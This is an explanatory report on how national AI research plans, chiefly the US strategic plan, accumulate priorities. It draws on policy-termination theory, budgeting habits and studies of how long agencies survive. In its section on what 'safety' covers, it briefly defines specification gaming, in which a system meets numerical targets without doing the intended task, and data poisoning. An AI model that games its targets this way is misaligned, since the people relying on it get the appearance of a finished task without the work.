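# How National AI Research Priorities Accumulate and Rarely Get Dropped

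## National AI research plans and what it means to drop a priority

A national AI research plan is a public document in which a government names the areas of AI research it wants its agencies to work on. A typical plan covers basic research, shared data and computing, technical standards, researcher training and the risks of the technology, and the government revises it every few years. Each area the plan names is a priority, whether or not the government funds it. The United States published its first National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan in 2016, with seven numbered headings called strategies. By 2023 the plan had nine, and no strategy had been removed.

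A national AI research plan is the natural place to ask a government for more AI safety research, meaning research on making AI systems reliable, controllable and free of serious harm. But adding a priority to a list that only grows may not shift any effort, since agencies can keep doing everything they did before. Whether it does depends on what kind of document the plan is and what it would mean for a priority to end.

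### Who writes the US plan and what the law requires

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science, leads work on the US plan through the interagency National Science and Technology Council, and agency staff do most of the drafting. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) came from the council's Select Committee on AI. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, chaired that committee, with rotating co-chairs from the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy. The writing team had 27 members, from agencies including NASA and the Department of Agriculture. Ten worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and one at NSF, which funds much of the country's university research.

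The 2023 update of the US National AI R&D Strategic Plan kept text from the 2016 and 2019 versions, took in public comments, and added a ninth strategy on international collaboration. The administration and the agencies had evaluated the eight strategies of 2019 and found them still broadly valid. The agencies that run the research programmes therefore had a say in whether to keep the strategies that cover those programmes.

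The 2016 and 2019 editions are older than the law that now requires a plan, the National AI Initiative Act, which dates from January 1, 2021. Under the U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee*, the part of that law that deals with the plan, an interagency committee had two years to write one and must update it at least every three. The plan must set "goals, priorities, and metrics" for seven jobs:

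- choosing the research areas that need federal leadership and investment
- funding long-term interdisciplinary work
- supporting research on ethical, safety and other societal issues
- providing data sets
- providing computing facilities
- coordinating education and training
- coordinating a network of research institutes

The law uses the verb "prioritize" for the first of these jobs, but no clause calls for the committee to name anything that agencies should stop doing.

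The council published its update in May 2023, so the next one was due in May 2026. Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* on August 20 that OSTP still owed an AI plan, which is consistent with a missed deadline.

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) ends the whole Initiative ten years after January 1, 2021, but sets no end date for any single priority inside it. Congress may well extend the Initiative, because the House Science Committee's charter for a January 2026 hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists reauthorizing the Act that created it as one reason for the hearing.

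### Why the plan does not come with money

A priority in a US research plan can weaken at every step of the funding process. The plan is an executive branch document, and only Congress can appropriate money, which it does in separate spending laws. The committee's only financial power is to propose a joint budget each year to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's budget request. The proposal is supposed to balance funding across the Initiative so that there is enough for its priorities. The president then sends a request to Congress, which may ignore it, and an agency that receives funds still has to design a programme and choose whom to pay.

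Even the Act mostly does not fund what it creates. NSF must set up research institutes, but only "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose". Congress authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2021 for an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but an authorization only allows Congress to appropriate the money later.

Other federal documents compete with the plan. OSTP and the budget office issue a yearly memorandum on research priorities, which is timed much more closely to the budget than the plan is. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) refers to the latest memorandum, for fiscal year 2028, and adds its own list of twelve enabling technologies, including AI and autonomy. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is easy to confuse with the research plan but is a separate document. According to *Trump's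 Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, OSTP director Michael Kratsios, White House adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote it within 180 days on the president's order. The Action Plan covers energy, exports and diplomacy, and recommends, among other things, that OSTP publish a new edition of the research plan.

The Action Plan gives some idea of how much direction can achieve without money. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited its 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. The administration had completed a public administrative output for seven, partly implemented 54, and had work in progress on nine. The audit, which counts only public evidence, could not verify any action on the other 33. Agencies had done best where they only had to issue a document, and worse where success depended on appropriations,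 construction or the agreement of others. The Action Plan has much more presidential weight behind it than the research plan does, which suggests that a research plan on its own would, if anything, do less.

### Four things that can end separately

Termination is the deliberate ending of a policy, programme, organization or stated goal. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, observed that scholars had few cases to study because ending things is unpleasant and politically hard. A year later he classified the things a government might end. According to the summary in *What Happens after Program Termination?* (Krause, Yi and Feiock, 2014), functions are the broadest category and the hardest to end completely, programmes are the narrowest and easiest, and organizations and policies are the other two. For a research plan, the more useful categories are headings in the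 plan, funded programmes, organizations and budget lines.

Keeping a heading in the plan requires no funding, and the committee can delete it at the next revision without any researcher losing a grant. A programme ends when an agency stops making awards, but its heading can stay in the plan for years afterwards. An institute award under the Act, for example, runs for five years, and the plan does not change if the institute then fails to win an extension on merit.

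A programme can also continue after the organization that designed it closes. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created a task force to design a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers, and ordered it to dissolve 90 days after its final report. NSF launched a pilot of the resource in 2024, after the task force had ended. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established in 2023, instead stayed open with different tasks. The House Science Committee recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

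Finally, Congress and the agencies' accountants control budget lines. Congress can cut a line to zero while a weakened programme continues on money from a general account, or it can fund a line that matches no heading in the plan. The statement that no US strategy has ever disappeared therefore covers only the plans' headings, not programmes, organizations or funding.

### Layering, conversion and drift

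Most change in government happens without anything ending. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, classifies such change by what happens to the old rules and whether anyone adds new ones. Its categories apply quite well to research priorities. Suppose a country's plan has a heading called "Reliable AI", with a grant programme under it.

- **Termination:** the next edition omits the heading, the ministry closes the grant programme, and its staff move to other work.
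- **Layering:** new elements go on top of old ones that stay in place. The ministry leaves "Reliable AI" alone and adds "Safe AI" below it, with a small pilot fund.
- **Conversion:** the name or form stays while people turn it to a different purpose. Officials who once funded reliable medical devices under "Reliable AI" start to fund drones that keep flying when an enemy jams their signals.
- **Drift:** the policy stays as it was while circumstances change around it. The call for proposals still asks for tests of image classifiers, years after the country's hospitals moved on to AI agents.

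Mahoney and Thelen's list has displacement where this one has termination. Displacement means removing old rules and introducing new ones, so it amounts to termination with a replacement.

Conversion and drift can look identical on paper because the heading stays the same in both cases. Conversion requires someone to decide on it, whereas drift happens when no one makes a decision. This matters for safety because an unchanged heading about testing AI systems could mean that officials have quietly built a modern programme under it, or that nobody has looked at it since 2016.

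Mahoney and Thelen also predict when each kind of change is likely, based on whether defenders of the status quo can block change and how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

The headings in US strategies leave a great deal of room for interpretation (one reads, in full, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems"), which points to the right-hand column of the table for the work done under them. The list of headings leaves little room, because a heading is either there or not. If agencies can defend their headings in committee, the table predicts layering for the list, and both kinds of change can happen at once.

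Layering can also weaken the policies already in place. In Mahoney and Thelen's example, European Social Democrats kept conservatives from dismantling public pension schemes but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones, which the conservatives hoped would gradually shift the balance away from public provision. A new safety heading in a research plan could, in principle, weaken older priorities in the same way if it attracted money and people.

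### A test for reprioritization

Reprioritizing means giving one item a larger share of money, staff or attention and another a smaller share. A research plan has therefore reprioritized toward safety only if safety's share rose and another item's share fell.

Suppose a government spends 100 million on AI research, including 5 million on safety, and then doubles both amounts. Officials can truthfully announce that they have doubled safety funding, but its share is still 5 percent, so the plan fails the test. If safety funding had instead risen to 20 million of the 200 million total, its share would be 10 percent and the plan would pass, even though spending on everything else would also have risen, from 95 to 180 million. Growth makes it much easier to reprioritize because no other budget has to be cut, but it also makes it easy to claim a change in priorities that has not happened.

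Shares must add up to the whole, so a gain for safety always means a loss somewhere else. The second half of the test is still useful because it forces someone to identify which category lost share. Suppose an agency relabels its existing reliability grants as safety grants. Safety's recorded share jumps and reliability's falls, but the researchers are doing the same work as before. Comparing the two categories exposes the relabeling, which someone looking at safety alone would miss.

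A priority's share of the headings in a plan doesn't show whether the government has dropped it. Safety was one of seven strategies in the 2016 US plan and one of nine in the 2023 version, so its share fell even though no one had decided to do less safety research.

Official figures rarely allow the test to be done properly. The U.S. Code requires the interagency committee to send Congress a yearly report with a breakdown of AI spending that covers six named departments and agencies, but it does not require a breakdown by strategy. The reports could therefore show how much the Department of Energy spends on AI without showing how much of that goes to safety.

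The test also cannot show what caused a shift, because Congress or a new president may have moved the money before the plan described the change.

### What "safety" covers in official plans

Strategy 4 of the 2023 edition covers both safety and security. For the National Science and Technology Council, safety means keeping a system from causing new harm, while security means checking that the system itself stays intact. The safety topics include testing methods that can keep up with larger models, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system stays within set bounds) and safer interaction between people and machines. One paragraph covers long-term risks, including specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task it was meant to do, and existential risk from artificial general intelligence. The council judged these risks hard to quantify and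 in need of more research. The security topics include weaknesses in the supply chain of AI tools and attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a system learns from.

The line between the two is not very firm. Metrics for "goal alignment", which most researchers would call a central safety problem, appear among the open questions in AI security, and bias appears among the safety and security concerns about large models.

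Ethics has its own heading, Strategy 3, which covers fairness, privacy, accountability and the effects of AI on society. It also covers explainability and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Many safety researchers regard interpretability as part of their field, so counting only Strategy 4 would leave out some of the work they consider safety research. Trustworthiness is the loosest of these terms. The council uses it broadly, in phrases such as "trustworthy, reliable, dependable, and safe", and a project can qualify as trustworthy AI research by addressing privacy alone. The Act is no more precise, grouping "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues" in a single clause with no minimum for any of them.

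These distinctions matter because support for safety can grow while support for related goals shrinks. According to the House Science Committee, the Action Plan recommends that CAISI, NSF and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA prioritize interpretability, control (keeping AI systems under human control) and robustness against attack. It also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. Together, these changes could count as a retreat from trustworthiness in the broad sense but an advance, at least on paper, in safety in the narrower sense. Searching official documents for the word "safety" would miss that advance, which came in the same year that CAISI dropped the word from its name.

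### Two readings of a growing list

One reading of the US record is that the lists of priorities simply grow. Each edition adds new ones, nobody has a strong enough reason to remove any, and agencies fit their existing work under whichever heading suits. If that is right, getting safety listed as a priority is easy and has little effect. Its share of money and staff should stay roughly flat, or change for reasons unrelated to the plan.

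Alternatively, stable headings may hide real shifts in emphasis. Mahoney and Thelen give good reasons to take this possibility seriously. In 1964 the US Congress set up the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission with deliberately weak powers, and officials, civil rights groups and courts then stretched the law into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Enforcement of workplace safety law has also varied widely between presidents under the same statute. A research heading leaves agencies at least as much discretion as either law, so its survival is weak evidence of what they do under it. If emphasis did shift, the text, grants and staff under the old headings should have changed substantially between editions, with identifiable losers.

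A national AI research plan could keep adding headings while its funding shifts between them. In that case, the length of the list would be a poor guide to what the plan actually prioritizes. Advocates of safety research should worry if the headings accumulate but the funding doesn't shift.

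## Why governments add more easily than they remove

In 1995 Newt Gingrich, the new Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, set out to abolish three federal departments and more than 280 programmes. His party held both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years, and he had bypassed seniority to put loyal members in charge of three key committees. By January 1996 that Congress had closed only one agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which President Clinton also wanted to close. Osborne and Plastrik (2000), in *Clearing the Decks*, blame organized resistance for most of the failure. Veterans, mayors, railway unions and subsidized businesses each defended the item that mattered to them. Moderate Republican senators traded votes to rescue programmes they liked, and Clinton vetoed most of the cuts that Congress passed.

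Political scientists have proposed several reasons, other than lack of will, why ending things is hard, and they disagree about who defends existing items. In some accounts, an old item can survive without any defenders. This matters for a research plan because a heading has far fewer defenders than a programme with staff and clients.

### Large losses for a few, small gains for many

Roger Douglas, who cut subsidies as New Zealand's finance minister in the 1980s, thought fights over subsidies favored the recipients. They are organized, while the people who pay each lose very little and often don't notice.

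The same imbalance can arise in a committee that writes a research plan. Suppose that dropping one heading would free staff time and money worth 10 units, which ten agencies would share equally, while an eleventh agency, the heading's champion, would lose 3. The government as a whole would gain 7 units. But suppose also that any agency that starts a serious fight over the list uses up 2 units of effort and goodwill. The champion will spend 2 to save 3, but none of the other ten will spend 2 to gain 1, so only the champion fights and the heading stays. The ten could share the burden of a single fight at 0.2 units each, but each would rather leave it to the other nine.

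The ten agencies could avoid this by paying the champion 3.5 units to give way, which would leave everyone better off. They could also vote on removing several headings at once. With five headings and five different champions, each champion would lose 3 units on its own heading and gain 1 on each of the other four, ending up 1 unit ahead. Even three headings would be enough to prevent a fight, because each champion would lose 3 and gain 2, and none would spend 2 to avoid a net loss of 1.

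Congress used a form of bundling to close military bases. An independent commission drew up a single list, which Congress had to accept or reject as a whole. More than 200 members of Congress complained on behalf of their districts, but in the summer of 1995, while Gingrich's drive was faltering, this process closed 79 installations and shrank 26 more. Osborne and Plastrik concede that the base closures had an advantage Gingrich lacked, since most politicians already agreed that the country needed fewer bases after the Cold War.

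Champions can protect one another's priorities without bundling them. A legislator on a spending committee can offer to support a colleague's programme in return for support for their own, and members of an interagency committee can trade support for priority headings in the same way.

The stakes in a research plan are probably much smaller than in the illustration. Deleting a heading that has no money of its own might free half a unit, and its champion might lose even less. In that case neither side has a reason to raise the subject, so the heading stays.

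### DeLeon's six obstacles

In a 1978 chapter, DeLeon gave six reasons why government organizations and policies last so long: intellectual reluctance, institutional permanence, dynamic conservatism, anti-termination coalitions, legal obstacles and high start-up costs. He was thinking mainly of organizations and programmes, and some of these obstacles apply to a list of research goals much more than others.

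| Obstacle | For a programme with staff and clients | For a heading in a plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Intellectual reluctance** | People dislike planning an ending or admitting that a policy failed | Just as strong |
| **Institutional permanence** | Founders build agencies to outlast them | Weak, because officials rewrite the plan every few years |
| **Dynamic conservatism** | Staff find new tasks when the old ones run out | Strong, because drafters can fit new topics under a broad heading |
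| **Anti-termination coalitions** | Staff and clients join forces against closure | Weak, unless money flows under the heading |
| **Legal obstacles** | Statutes, contracts and employment rights slow closure | Strong only where the law tells the plan to cover a subject |
| **High start-up costs** | Closure takes money and political effort before it saves anything | Close to zero |

The US plan faces a serious legal obstacle to dropping priorities, because the National AI Initiative Act lists subjects that the plan must cover. A committee could rename or merge the headings, but it could hardly leave out the subjects.

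Reluctance and dynamic conservatism explain most of why priority headings persist, and neither requires anyone to oppose removing them. If deLeon is right, headings should mostly persist without dispute while officials change what they do under them, which Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

### Policies that create their own defenders

A policy can create some of its own defenders. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews how it can happen. In the simplest case, a policy gives a group something valuable, which Pierson calls "spoils", and the recipients organize to keep it and then ask for more. After Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, veterans organized and demanded further improvements.

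A policy can also give a group the means to organize. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join. Union membership rose faster and settled at a higher level in countries with this arrangement. A group also gains influence when a government comes to depend on it for information or skilled people. Research funding seems especially prone to this, because officials often have to ask the scientists they fund which research to support.

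Pierson describes a slower process, lock-in, in which people arrange their lives around a policy until changing it would be very disruptive. US Social Security pays today's pensioners out of today's contributions. Moving to private savings would force one generation of workers to pay twice, once for their parents' retirement and once for their own. Pierson says this is partly why Ronald Reagan failed to restructure the system. Britain's earnings-related pension scheme was much less mature, so Margaret Thatcher was able to shift provision heavily toward private pensions.

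*Policy Persistence*, by the economists Coate and Morris, turned a similar idea into a formal theory, in which a policy gives its beneficiaries reasons to take actions that raise the amount they would pay to keep it. In a simple version with invented numbers, a grant programme is worth 5 a year to a laboratory and costs everyone else 3. The laboratory could do other work worth 4, so it would lose only 1 if the grants stopped, and a government that weighs both sides would stop them. The laboratory then buys specialized equipment and lets its other skills lapse, and the value of that other work falls to 1. Stopping the grants would now cost the laboratory 4, more than the 3 everyone else would save, so the same government keeps the programme.

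If the government had ended the grants early and paid the laboratory 1 a year in compensation, the laboratory would still have had 5 and everyone else would have paid 1 instead of 3. Coate and Morris show that politics can produce sequences like this, where a different course would have made some people better off and nobody worse off.

This depends on the policy benefiting someone. A research programme that pays for doctoral students and equipment should gain defenders quickly. A priority listed without a programme gives researchers a phrase to cite in grant applications and perhaps a seat at a consultation, and I expect few of them would organize to defend it.

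Pierson's argument offers some hope for small fields. He expects policy feedback to matter most where interest groups are not yet well established, because a slight early advantage tends to reinforce itself. In the early 1960s, when the US women's movement had few organizations, even weak federal initiatives helped shape it. One was a network of state commissions that subsidized communication within the movement. Modest grants for AI safety research, made while the field is young, could therefore matter more than their size suggests.

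Feedback can also work against a policy. US regulation of business around 1970 applied to many industries at once, and executives responded by forming or reviving organizations to oppose it. Reformers came to see the Civil War pensions as a patronage scandal, and that view held back federal social spending for decades. Pierson acknowledged that the research consisted of illustrations and that nobody knew how common these effects were.

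### Avoiding blame

Voters tend to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in the 1980s that politicians therefore often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. A politician who ends a programme hears from the people who lost by it and from few of those who gained. It is safer to keep the subject off the agenda or let someone else decide.

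Osborne and Plastrik describe how Michigan closed a failing community college in Highland Park. Governor John Engler wanted to close it, but some legislators resisted. The legislature passed two budgets for the college, one for a normal year and one that would fund it only briefly before it closed. Engler signed the short one and vetoed the other. The college closed, and the legislators could still say they had voted to fund it.

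Whether a government deletes a heading from its research plan depends largely on how the deletion would look. Deleting the heading on AI safety would make the government easy to criticize, whereas keeping it and funding little under it would attract hardly any attention. Headings with moral weight, such as safety and ethics, should therefore be the hardest to delete, although the research under them is much less protected than the headings themselves.

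Blame avoidance does not protect an item that a government's own supporters dislike. For example, the AI Action Plan recommends deleting parts of NIST's risk framework, and removing that text could earn the government credit with its supporters.

### Last year's budget as the starting point

No finance ministry has the time to justify every line of spending from scratch each year. Aaron Wildavsky, who studied US federal budgeting in the 1960s, described how officials instead treat last year's amount as a base, leave it largely alone and argue over the increase. Each agency expects to keep its base and get a fair share of any growth. Pierson describes the same habit in policymaking generally, where officials facing a very complicated problem rely on existing policies and make small changes.

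The habit of protecting existing budgets slows reprioritization without ruling it out. Suppose a ministry spends 100 million on AI research, including 5 million on safety, and the total grows by 3 percent a year. If safety gets only a proportional share of the growth, it stays at 5 percent indefinitely. If the ministry freezes everything else at 95 million and gives safety the whole increase, safety reaches about 18 percent after five years without a cash cut to any other programme, though inflation would still erode their budgets. If the total doesn't grow, safety can gain only if the ministry cuts something else, which this habit makes difficult.

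The drafters of a plan start from the previous edition, much as budget makers start from the previous budget, and each old heading stays unless someone argues for removing it. In one respect a plan is even more prone to growth than a budget, because nothing limits the number of headings, whereas a budget has a total that makes each claim compete at least a little with the others.

### The responsiveness trap

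These mechanisms explain why old items stay, but not why governments keep adding new ones. *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (Adam, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) attributes the additions to what voters expect of democratic governments. A government that ignores people's problems risks losing office, and because existing policies are difficult to dismantle, it responds with an amendment or a new policy. Politicians get their credit when they adopt the policy, then turn to the next demand. Lower-level officials are left to implement it, often without enough money or staff.

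A government loses legitimacy whether it refuses demands or meets them all. It loses support immediately when it refuses a demand, but meeting every demand slowly overburdens the officials, public debates and evaluations that good policy depends on.

Accumulation also makes removal harder, because it becomes difficult to tell which policies are working. In *More Policies. More Progress. More Problems*, a Cambridge University Press blog post about their book, Adam and colleagues give the example of a fall in smoking among young people. Warning labels, smoking bans, age limits and prevention programmes may each have contributed, and nobody can say how much. An official who wanted to drop one of them would struggle to show that it had failed. The effects of research priorities are probably even harder to separate, since a result may take a decade to appear and may draw on work under several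 priorities.

Even liberalization can add rules. Governments that decriminalized abortion introduced detailed rules on when it is legal, and governments that lifted bans on prostitution began to regulate it like other service industries. Welfare cuts often add conditions and exemptions.

Adam and colleagues don't think governments should respond by cutting policies on a large scale. They see accumulation as largely a product of progress, and point out that few people would want to go back to the environmental law of the 1950s. A research plan's list of priorities may likewise have grown partly because AI raised more problems in 2023 than it did in 2016.

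A research plan should fall into the trap easily, because each new worry about AI comes with an obvious request, and granting it takes a page of text. This helps advocates of safety research get a heading, but it also helps everyone who makes a later request.

The list's eventual length depends on removals as well as additions. If a government adds one heading at each revision, and each existing heading has a one in ten chance of being removed each time, the list stops growing at around ten. The US record doesn't rule out that removal rate, so its two revisions without a removal are only weak evidence that headings cannot be removed. Seven headings could have been removed in 2019 and eight in 2023, and if each had an independent one in ten chance of removal, there was about a 21 percent chance that none would be removed.

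### When governments do end things

Eugene Bardach, who wrote one of the founding articles on policy termination in 1976, argued that several conditions make a policy easier to end. They include a change of government, a period of turbulence that unsettles people's expectations, the discrediting of the ideas behind the policy, and some way to soften the effect on those who lose from the change.

A new government has no need to defend its predecessor's choices. *How do populist discourses influence policy termination?* (Bhatia, 2025) examines two Ontario cases in which populist leaders ended the province's carbon cap-and-trade programme and repealed its sexual health curriculum. Bhatia argues that the leaders used discourse to build a compelling story, mobilize a coalition and make disruptive methods look legitimate. Their task was also easier because the cabinet normally controls the legislature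 in a parliamentary system, while an American reformer usually needs two chambers and a president to agree. The headings of the US research plan are an exception, because the executive branch can change them without a vote.

The evidence on whether fiscal crises lead governments to cut programs is mixed. Osborne and Plastrik argue that a crisis gives a government something like a company's bottom line. In Canada in the early 1990s, almost 30 cents of every federal tax dollar went on interest, and the Liberal government that took office in 1993 cut business subsidies and sold state assets. But Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political learning from rare events*, studied US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that politicians were less likely to end them when deficits were high. They reason that ending an agency costs money, so governments short of money put it off. The two findings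 may be compatible, since stopping a subsidy saves money at once and closing an agency may not. Deleting a heading from a plan costs and saves almost nothing, so a fiscal crisis should make little difference to whether headings are removed.

DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, named saving money, inefficiency and political ideology as three rationales for ending programmes, and judged that ideology appeared to matter most. Ideology can also keep a failing policy going. Harris (1997), in *Policy termination*, describes how an Israeli Labor government bailed out the country's failing kibbutzim, or collective communities, despite severe pressure on the budget. If ideology does dominate, a change in the governing party's beliefs about AI may do more to end a research priority than evidence that it has stopped producing results.

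Compensation is the most direct way to reduce resistance from someone like the champion in the earlier illustration. When Minnesota's Department of Revenue reviewed its work in the late 1980s, it found three employees still operating comptometers, a forerunner of the adding machine. Managers got rid of the machines, retrained the operators and gave them other jobs, so nobody had much reason to fight the change. Similarly, DeLeon wanted agencies to have enough incentive to evaluate their programmes and end the deficient ones themselves. For a research agency, that might mean keeping the money it saved.

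In 1978 the policy scholar Robert Behn turned such observations into twelve hints for anyone trying to end a policy. *ソフトサイエンス* ("soft science", 1979), a column of abstracts from the Operations Research Society of Japan, lists them. On tactics, Behn advises against floating trial balloons, compromising, holding a vote in the legislature or trespassing on its powers. On persuasion, he suggests widening the group that wants the policy gone, concentrating on the harm it does, using ideological shifts to bring out that harm, and campaigning for a new policy instead of against the old one. His practical hints are to put an outsider in charge, accept higher costs in the short term, buy off the beneficiaries and end only what is necessary.

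Iris Geva-May, who wrote about policy termination in the early 2000s, put more weight on timing and advised people who want to end a policy to be ready when a window of opportunity opens.

Behn's advice against trial balloons is hard to reconcile with the way governments revise research plans. A Request for Information that named the headings a government might drop would give each heading's champions time to organize. The Pentagon had this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when the law required it to announce base closures in advance and hold public hearings. Bob Stone, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, recalled that everyone who wanted to keep a base open had time to mobilize. Skipping consultation would help a committee remove headings, but it would also remove a check on officials who want to drop a priority for bad reasons. Behn warned that his hints guaranteed nothing, and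 the abstract raises unresolved questions about whether the executive may legitimately end policies on its own.

Hogwood and Peters (1982) argued in *The Dynamics of Policy Change* that most terminated policies are replaced by a successor, so scholars who looked only for endings had partly missed the point. The drafters of a national AI plan could likewise merge two priorities into a new one without announcing that either had ended. Anyone checking whether the government had dropped them would then have to trace their money and staff into the new one.

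### How much the early cases can prove

Much of this theory rests on a few case studies. *Closing the Massachusetts public training schools* (Behn, 1976) relies heavily on interviews about how the state closed its institutions for young offenders. *The Policy Termination Process* (Kirkpatrick, Lester and Peterson, 1999) collects the variables that earlier scholars thought important and applies them to a single case, the end of federal revenue sharing in 1986. Some scholars concluded that terminations depended on luck and weren't worth studying systematically.

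The way scholars chose their cases is a bigger problem than how few they studied. Someone who studies only successful terminations will find new governments, ideological shifts and skilful tactics, but can't tell how often the same conditions were present when nothing ended. As a partial remedy, Harris suggested studying policies that survived even though a government had strong reasons to end them. Gingrich's 1995 drive is an example. It had a new majority, a clear ideology and a determined leader, but it closed only one agency.

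## How often agencies, programmes and laws end

Gingrich's Congress ended more agencies than the one Osborne and Plastrik counted. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, names three others that closed in 1995: the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. The Bureau of Mines disappeared. Congress refused to fund it, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months, according to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*. But most of the National Biological Service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, and a new board took over what remained of the Interstate Commerce Commission's work.

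The number of endings a researcher finds depends on what they count as an ending and which agencies they follow. Political scientists who made different choices have found annual rates that differ by a factor of eleven.

### How researchers measure survival

The standard method is event-history analysis, which medical researchers also use to follow patients after treatment. Researchers record when each agency began and whether and when it ended, then estimate the hazard rate, the chance that a surviving agency will end in a given year.

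Suppose one agency opens in 2000 and closes in 2004. A second opens in 2001 and a third in 2003, and both still exist when the study stops in 2010. Together the three have existed for 4 + 9 + 7 = 20 years, and one has ended, so the hazard is 1 in 20, or 5 percent a year. An agency with that hazard has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year and about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten. The two surviving agencies count toward the estimate even though their closing dates are unknown.

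Ignoring how long each agency existed can badly distort the death rate. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, calculates a rate of 1.1 percent a year for a sample of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 57 percent of which had ended. That figure spreads the endings over the whole period, as if every agency had existed from the start. Dividing the 227 endings by the agencies' combined 6,299 years of existence gives 3.6 percent a year.

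Researchers often use a Cox model to find out what makes endings more likely. The model lets the underlying hazard, or risk of ending, vary freely with an agency's age and estimates how much each circumstance multiplies it. For example, if a hostile president multiplies the hazard by 1.5, an agency with a 4 percent chance of ending that year has about a 6 percent chance instead.

### Nearly immortal, or gone within a generation

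Herbert Kaufman published the first systematic count, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, in 1976. He found that of the 175 US executive agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (15 percent) were gone by 1973. If the risk was constant, about 0.3 percent ended each year, and half of such agencies would last more than 200 years.

Later writers have muddled this result. Lewis sets the 27 endings against 421 agencies, but that total includes agencies that appear only on Kaufman's 1973 list and so, by definition, had not ended. Glor reports the 27 endings as a 27 percent death rate.

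Lewis used the government's manual to follow 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. That is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62 percent. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so an average of 3.8 percent, or about one in 26, ended each year. At that rate, 14 percent of agencies would last fifty years, whereas 85 percent of those in Kaufman's study did.

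Carpenter and Lewis reanalysed these data in *Political learning from rare events*. They removed the agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary, corrected some records, and still found 227 endings among 398 agencies.

Boin and colleagues studied an older group, the 63 federal organizations that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. Sixteen still existed in 2007. The average risk of ending was 2.5 percent a year, but that average describes few of them well, because 19 lasted five years or less and 20 lasted at least fifty.

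| Study | Agencies followed | Number that ended | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 27 | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 47 | 2.5% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 created 1946–97, excluding temporary ones | 227 | 3.6% |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–97 | 251 | 3.8% |

### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Kaufman had only two lists, fifty years apart, so he could not see any agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. At least 34 of the 63 New Deal organizations did exactly that, since 54 percent of them lasted no more than twelve years. (Some would have been outside his sample anyway, because he covered only executive departments, whose agencies may be more durable than independent ones.)

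The agencies on Kaufman's 1923 list were also unusually unlikely to close. Many carried out core state functions that dated back to the early republic, and they had already survived the years in which young agencies are most likely to close. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

Kaufman and Lewis also treated reorganization differently. Kaufman recorded an ending only when an organization and all its parts had disappeared. Lewis did not count a simple name change or the transfer of a whole agency, but did count an ending when the name, location and functions had all changed, even if the staff and some of the work continued elsewhere.

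Whether replacements count as endings matters a great deal, because most endings are replacements. The political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, who argued that most terminated policies have successors, catalogued 2,245 beginnings, endings and replacements of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Glor reports that 14 percent of these events were outright terminations, and that in 49 percent a new body succeeded an old one. Glor also found 24 endings of ministries in Norway between 1947 and 2010, and the government simply disbanded the ministry in only one of them.

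If Peters and Hogwood's American proportions held for Lewis's agencies, about 22 percent of the endings would have been outright terminations, at a rate of roughly 0.8 percent a year. That is only two and a half times Kaufman's rate, and the births his count missed and the age of the agencies he sampled could plausibly explain the remaining difference. The calculation is rough, because Peters and Hogwood looked at much smaller units than Lewis did and may have counted some transfers that he left out. Still, Kaufman's and Lewis's findings are compatible. A typical new US agency loses its separate identity within a couple of decades, but the government much more rarely gives up the work.

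### Programmes and laws

Programmes are more like the items in a research plan than agencies are, because an agency can drop one programme and start another without reorganizing itself. Kevin Corder's 2004 study followed federal credit programmes, which lend money or guarantee loans, from 1974. According to Glor, 56 percent ended within 26 years. If all of them had existed from the start, the hazard would have been about 3.2 percent a year. The true figure was probably higher, because some programmes began later and had less time to end. Credit programmes may not be typical, and Glor warns against drawing general conclusions from them.

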